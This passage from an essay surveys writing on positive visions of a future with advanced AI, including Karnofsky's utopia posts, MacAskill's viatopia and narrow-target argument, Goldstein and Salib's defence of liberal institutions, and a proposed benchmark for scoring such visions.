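Karnofsky hopes that people will improve the real world slowly, through many separate decisions, rather than build any of these utopias from a plan. For example, great emotional calm might become easy to attain. Many people might then choose it, while others complain that it is making life less interesting and some fraction of the world decides against it. He thinks this process is much better than inventing utopias and arguing about them. Anyone who can dimly imagine a satisfying utopia should therefore expect the real one to be far better if all goes well, which he calls "far from a given".

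Karnofsky's example is sex, which many people now treat about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do. This would have alarmed earlier generations, but people who want to be monogamous still can be, generally without pressure to change, and Karnofsky thinks the changes have done more good than harm. A change that sounds terrible when we imagine everyone making it may be fine when each person can choose whether to make it. He also thinks it is reasonable for people to resist a very different world when they haven't gone through the steps that lead to it.

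Small steps let people notice mistakes and go back, which is an advantage over a plan. But they also give people time to get used to changes, including bad ones. Someone who feels fine after 300 years of gradual change may have seen the world improve, or may just have adjusted to the changes.

In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* (Cold Takes, January 2023), Karnofsky discusses how separate choices can also add up to something nobody wanted. Employers today have to allow some leisure because people insist on it. With digital people, a business could keep copying its most productive workers just as they are about to start work and give them no leisure, and rivals might have to do the same to survive. He hopes that ordinary people will own shares in such businesses and spend the proceeds on good lives, which might cost very little by then. On balance, he guesses that people's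 lives will improve in the long run, but he is far from confident.

If a good future depends on a long process, anything that cuts the process short is especially bad, so Karnofsky returns to his starting point, the importance of preventing catastrophes. Readers can accept his argument without liking any of the worlds he describes, but they have to trust the process. He calls that trust a kind of "faith in the unseen".

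### The problem of speed

The process takes time, and Karnofsky's own thesis about this century implies there may not be much. In the same January 2023 post, he suggests AI could produce the equivalent of hundreds of years of scientific and technological progress in a few months. Even if 300 years of change took three years, people would have to absorb a century's worth every year, but they would still need about two decades to see how a new way of raising children turns out.

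*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI speeds up progress this much, society by default won't have time for long deliberation or "slow trial and error". The paper isn't responding to Karnofsky's utopia posts. The objection to those posts comes from comparing his two positions, and he doesn't address it in *Visualizing Utopia*.

He had already given a partial answer three months earlier. In Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, he ranks four ways the transition to a radically different world could go. In the worst, AI systems with aims of their own push humans aside. In the second worst, rival powers race to multiply digital people and spread through space. In the second best, countries negotiate limits in advance. In the best, they cooperate closely enough to put off every irreversible step, and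 people could then spend a long period deciding together what they want. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this period the "Long Reflection". On this view, people have to slow down before they can proceed by small steps.

Karnofsky later came close to accepting the objection outright. In a July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he called "too fast" his central theme. He said that adapting to events as they happen is usually the right approach, and that if this were an option with AI, he would be tempted to work on something else. He thinks AI is an exception because progress could be explosive, so people have to prepare in advance.

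By his own account, slowing down has become harder to count on since then. In July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that too many people developing AI want to race, rejecting the common view that they would all like to slow down but feel forced to race. An agreement can help people who would all slow down if the others did, but it is much harder to get one from people who don't want to slow down.

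His writing on digital people suggests another answer, though he doesn't offer it himself. A digital community running a hundred times faster than biological humans would live through 300 years in three calendar years, enough for plenty of trial and error. Its members could also send copies of themselves to try out different ways of life and report back, as Karnofsky imagines them doing with meditation. But biological humans would be left behind, and somebody would have to set up the community first. Karnofsky warns that a ruler with access to the software could reset the community to an earlier state whenever anyone threatened their power, and that how people set up a world of digital people could irreversibly determine whether it goes well. The people who write the first rules would work at ordinary human speed, with no earlier attempt to learn from.

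## Other ways to describe a good future with AI

People who have to write the first rules for a radically different world might do better with some idea of their goal. In a 2018 research agenda, Allan Dafoe identified the study of such goals as a separate field, AI ideal governance. Its researchers ask what the institutions around AI should eventually look like, including what a company committed to safety would put in its constitution.

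### Whether visions are worth having

Critics call such ideals dangerous, demotivating and useless. In 2022, one defender of the field used Karnofsky's survey to try to answer all three criticisms.

Part of the danger is that an ideal society may force one way of life on everyone. The defender cited the freedom description that won the survey, which shows that a utopia can let people choose for themselves. The defender also said its high score suggests that people dislike utopias that don't allow this, but that is less certain because the winning world also made everyone rich.

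Ideals might also lead people to excuse terrible means, as Popper feared. The defender replied that a utopia can be a provisional goal, which people replace when they think of something better. Planners would then have less reason to suppress criticism. But people who have already given up a lot for a goal don't easily replace it.

The defender argued that different things motivate different people, and that some will work harder for a hopeful future than to avert a catastrophe. The defender had no real answer to the complaint at the center of Karnofsky's dilemma, that ideal societies look weird and put people off, and admitted that weird ones may well be ineffective.

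The objection that describing utopia is useless is easier to answer, because goals affect policy. In 2021 the World Economic Forum published six scenarios for an economy with advanced AI. Someone who wants machines to take over only the tedious jobs might encourage AI that works alongside people, while someone who wants them to take over all work has more reason to support a universal basic income.

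In three studies published in 2018, psychologists tested whether utopian thinking makes people more engaged with their society. In the first, 341 people in the United States and Britain spent about five minutes describing their ideal society. They then rated how much they valued and practised utopian thinking, how satisfied they were with their society, how much they wanted to volunteer or donate to bring about change, and how appealing they found escapist daydreams. People keener on utopian thinking tended to want change more and to be more critical of their society, but they were also more drawn to escapism.

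Those are only correlations, but in the second study, prompting people to think about a utopia strengthened their intentions to criticise and change society. The third study suggested that the effect comes from imagining the ideal first and then comparing the present with it.

The studies measured intentions, which are easy to express without acting on them. They also tested the effect of imagining one's own utopia, and the researchers deliberately ignored what the utopias contained. People are unlikely to find a perfect society dull or alien if they invented it themselves, so the problem Karnofsky describes starts when they show it to somebody else.

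### Staying close to the present

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei describes AI curing diseases and reducing poverty. This puts the essay near the conservative end of Karnofsky's range, where the three faults hardly arise.

Karnofsky took a similar approach when 80,000 Hours asked him about the benefits of AI in July 2025. He put health first and credited Amodei's essay for the point. AI might end disease, and perhaps ageing too. It could also help people get rid of any mental trouble they don't regard as part of themselves. His smaller examples were the kind of advice people now get from well-informed friends, better forecasts of the results of our actions, and help wording emails so they don't annoy anyone.

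Karnofsky didn't mention digital people until the interviewer asked. He then wondered whether he had flinched away from the subject "because it could be so good and it could be so bad", and said that many of the benefits might come from wild changes like that. He was also unsure whether faster progress is always good. He suggested that people who campaign for more growth may end up like a farmer who prayed for rain and now prays for the floods to stop.

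Karnofsky said he works on the risks because he expects the benefits to come by default. In 2021, he worried that people who can't picture a good future would care too little about protecting it. The two views are compatible, but there is less need to describe the benefits if they are as obvious as he now thinks.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* criticizes *Machines of Loving Grace*, among others. It is a 2026 survey of ideas about life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that has reshaped the whole economy. The survey's author complains that the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, mostly promise cured diseases, clean energy and less work. The author thinks these goals are well worth fighting for but leave the hard questions open. A world in which AI cures cancer and changes little else probably won't last, because someone will develop AI further. Abundance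 can't give everyone high status, because one person gains status only when another loses it. People would also still have to settle who holds power.

The author also complains that most visions, including much more radical ones, leave out the transition. Before abundance arrives, there may be a period when AI is advancing fast, the institutions for cooperation aren't ready, and everybody has a reason to compete for power. What people do then could decide which future they get. Amodei does discuss peace and governance in his essay, so the complaint about power is a little unfair to him.

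Such lists also include little about how people would live with AI systems that might matter morally. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill asked what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He called the current vision "just a void" and said he had no clue.

### Scoring visions for detail

UtopiaBench, a benchmark proposed in 2026, is meant to encourage good, specific and plausible visions of the future. Its proposer observed that AI safety researchers often write detailed stories about disaster, which helps them find and prevent risks, but have no shared picture of success. The proposer also thought that visions can be self-fulfilling. For instance, AI companies could not raise so much money if few people believed that transformative AI was coming.

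Each vision receives a chess-style Elo rating for each of the three qualities. The winner of a match takes points from the loser, and more if the result was a surprise. On the usual scale, a player 200 points ahead should win about 76% of the time. Here the contestants are essays. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 automatically scores new ones, and people can vote too.

*Machines of Loving Grace* ranked first early on, although the proposer didn't think it was a great vision of utopia. Elo ratings only compare entries with each other, so an entry can rank first without being good. It's also awkward for an Anthropic model to judge an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. One commenter objected to using a language model as a judge at all. The proposer replied that its votes were meant to get the project started and shouldn't dominate once more than a few people had voted.

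Commenters also argued about whether a vision of a good future must explain how to reach it. One wanted to exclude Amodei's essay because it describes a world after the problems have been solved. This commenter thought an entry should at least try to explain how people make AI systems safe and prevent extreme concentrations of power, and that dates would help expose gaps. Another strongly disagreed, arguing that if a vision convinces people that one plausible future is better than another, they can use it to make plans, even if they can't yet carry them out.

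The second commenter is right that people can compare futures before they know how to reach them. The strict rule would also disqualify every world in *Visualizing Utopia*, since Karnofsky assumed the necessary technology and policy. But a vision without a path doesn't show whether its future is reachable, which is part of what "plausible" ought to mean. A third participant suggested labelling the visions that include a path, so readers could filter for them.

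The proposer doesn't mention Karnofsky but accepts a similar trade-off, saying that it is hard for one vision to have all three qualities. The benchmark could test Karnofsky's dilemma. If detail puts readers off, more specific visions should get lower ratings for goodness. The test would need human judges. They would have to see the same world described at different lengths, because people who write very detailed utopias may also have unusual tastes.

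One commenter thought all this detail was a mistake and seriously recommended a future at the radical end of Karnofsky's range. They argued that if engineers can rewrite what minds find rewarding, varied and interesting lives have no special value, and the best outcome is for nearly every mind to feel perfect bliss.

### Describing a process

An author can also describe how people would arrive at a good future and leave open what it contains. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls such a vision a generator, as opposed to a destination. Unlike a destination, a generator can succeed even if it leads to a future no one expected. One destination in the survey is a "cosmic bargain", in which humanity accepts a limited share of the universe and much more powerful AI systems take the rest. Liberal pluralism, in which many communities pursue their own ideas of a good life and anyone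 may leave, is a generator.

The survey doesn't mention Karnofsky, but Nozick's framework and the waiting room with four doors are both clearly generators. Generators avoid the three faults the same way abstract utopias do, and they are just as hard to picture. The survey accepts this and leaves concrete pictures of daily life to others.

Someone strong enough to overrule any community also has to protect the right to leave, and nobody can leave that protector's jurisdiction. The survey adds a worse possibility, that someone could design digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives are going. To prevent that, the protector would have to control what kinds of minds people may create. A rule against imposing permanent values would also have to be more or less permanent itself. The author suggests treating it like a constitution, which is hard but not impossible to amend.

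The best-known proposal of this kind is viatopia, which *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines as a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. Plausibly, the risk of existential catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. MacAskill avoids detail because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures are like, so even a picture that everyone loved could be a mistake. Karnofsky's main reason for avoiding it is that it repels readers.

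Forethought's 2026 essay on viatopia contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a final state, and with protopianism, which improves the world bit by bit without aiming at one. Protopianism is close to the small steps Karnofsky favours. MacAskill objects that it doesn't help people decide what to do first when AI brings many huge problems at once. They might speed AI up to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and someone who looks only for the next improvement may choose the faster cures and damage the long-term future. Under viatopia, people would choose the option that leaves society better able to steer its future.

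In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib doubt that anyone needs the new goal. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage even a future with advanced AI and settlements across space. They cite Karnofsky's blog on growth and on whether values could become permanently fixed, but don't discuss his writing on utopia. Because they defend institutions and leave outcomes open, they don't have to make a particular way of life sound attractive.

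Goldstein and Salib's main objection to viatopia concerns its formal definition, a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a small group of well-meaning people who could seize power and end democracy. The coup would have a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the best outcome, so its expected value is 10%. A liberal strategy would certainly produce a society worth 45%. The liberal strategy is far better, but only the coup could produce viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which one a viatopian should choose.

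The example counts against anyone who cares only about crossing the threshold, and MacAskill doesn't seem to. In an essay with Fin Moorhouse, he uses a similar 50% threshold for a "mostly-great" future and says it isn't special, since going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. By that reasoning he should prefer the liberal strategy. But then viatopia is a convenient label for a good position, and the choice of strategy depends entirely on expected value.

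Goldstein and Salib have a more practical objection to the long reflection, which Karnofsky included in his best case for the transition. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries, so a society that wanted to prepare for radical change for 200 years would have to block even modest growth, and perhaps ban AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection only means that people debate what is valuable while life continues, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries. The objection is strongest against a pause on everything, but a society could instead delay a few irreversible decisions, such as who owns other star systems, and let most of its economy grow.

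### The narrow target

MacAskill challenges Karnofsky's optimism more directly by arguing that a world can be wonderful and still achieve only a small fraction of what it could have. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 2% of the best possible value (0.2 × 10%). Making the future as good as possible whenever humanity survives would gain 72% (0.8 × 90%), or 36 times as much.

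The calculation depends on the 10% figure, which MacAskill and Moorhouse defend by describing a "common-sense utopia". In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There are no wars, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. This sounds a lot like the winner of Karnofsky's survey, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it could contain a serious moral flaw that its inhabitants never notice.

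A future that seems good to the people in it might be far too small. If happy lives add value, a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a single flourishing solar system, but the people in the solar system would feel no loss. Citizens might also own digital beings who enjoy their work but could have had much better lives. Giving every digital being a vote could be a mistake too, because they might soon outnumber humans and take control of society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, a world of art, friendship and hard-won achievement wastes resources that could have produced bliss, but if other things matter as well, a world of pure bliss would miss almost everything of value.

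MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future is like the product of such factors, not their average. For example, if a society achieves 80% of what is possible on each of five factors, the average is 80%, but the product is only about 33% (0.8⁵). A society that achieves 100% on four factors and 5% on the fifth ends up with 5% of the possible value. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, and people are unlikely to reach one without deliberately trying to find out what is best.

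MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this isn't intuitive. They measure value by gambles, so a future worth less than half of a near-best one is worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of the near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Most people would surely prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish what one should hope for from what one may choose, since gambling with everyone's lives could be wrong even at good odds. But they also think the intuition is mistaken, because most plausible moral theories are hard to satisfy.

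On a theory that counts value in proportion to resources, people would have to use nearly all the reachable galaxies for almost exactly the right thing to make the future mostly great. A theory that puts a low ceiling on value looks easier to satisfy, unless it counts good and bad things separately. In that case, even one part in 10²² of resources spent on bad things could keep the future from being mostly great. Someone could take that result as a reason to distrust the theory, because the common-sense utopia seems more obviously good than any of these theories seems true.

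Karnofsky can accept much of this, since the common-sense utopia is already much better than the present. The argument is a stronger objection to his hope that many separate choices will lead to a future better than anyone can now imagine. People choosing for themselves will probably fix what bothers them, but they have much less reason to fix a flaw that harms only beings without power, or one where the loss is good lives that never come to exist.

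Goldstein and Salib reply that arguments of this kind ignore what institutions do. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrial capitalism was pushing wages down and concentrating wealth. He was wrong that it was heading for a crisis, because liberal societies responded with welfare states and laws against monopoly. Standard Oil lost its dominance of the oil market, and the first companies to claim resources in space may lose control of them too. Democracy only requires voters to notice that things are going badly and remove the government, not to know the best policy in advance.

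Goldstein and Salib don't promise a near-best future. They would choose liberal institutions even if those achieved only 10% of what is possible, as long as no others would achieve more. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace democracy to reach a near-best future, though MacAskill doesn't propose that, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that many of his practical proposals are liberal. It is a weaker answer to his worry about flaws that nobody notices. In arguing for markets, they measure welfare by whether people get what they prefer, and they concede that fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consists of something else.

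Factory farming is the hardest case for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals a year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, and liberal democracies, where the animals can't vote, have allowed it for decades. AI systems might fare somewhat better, since Goldstein and Salib consider giving some of them votes. But they also suggest limiting the total share of AI votes so that AI systems can't outvote humans. Under such a limit, an AI population with a serious grievance would still need human voters to care about it.
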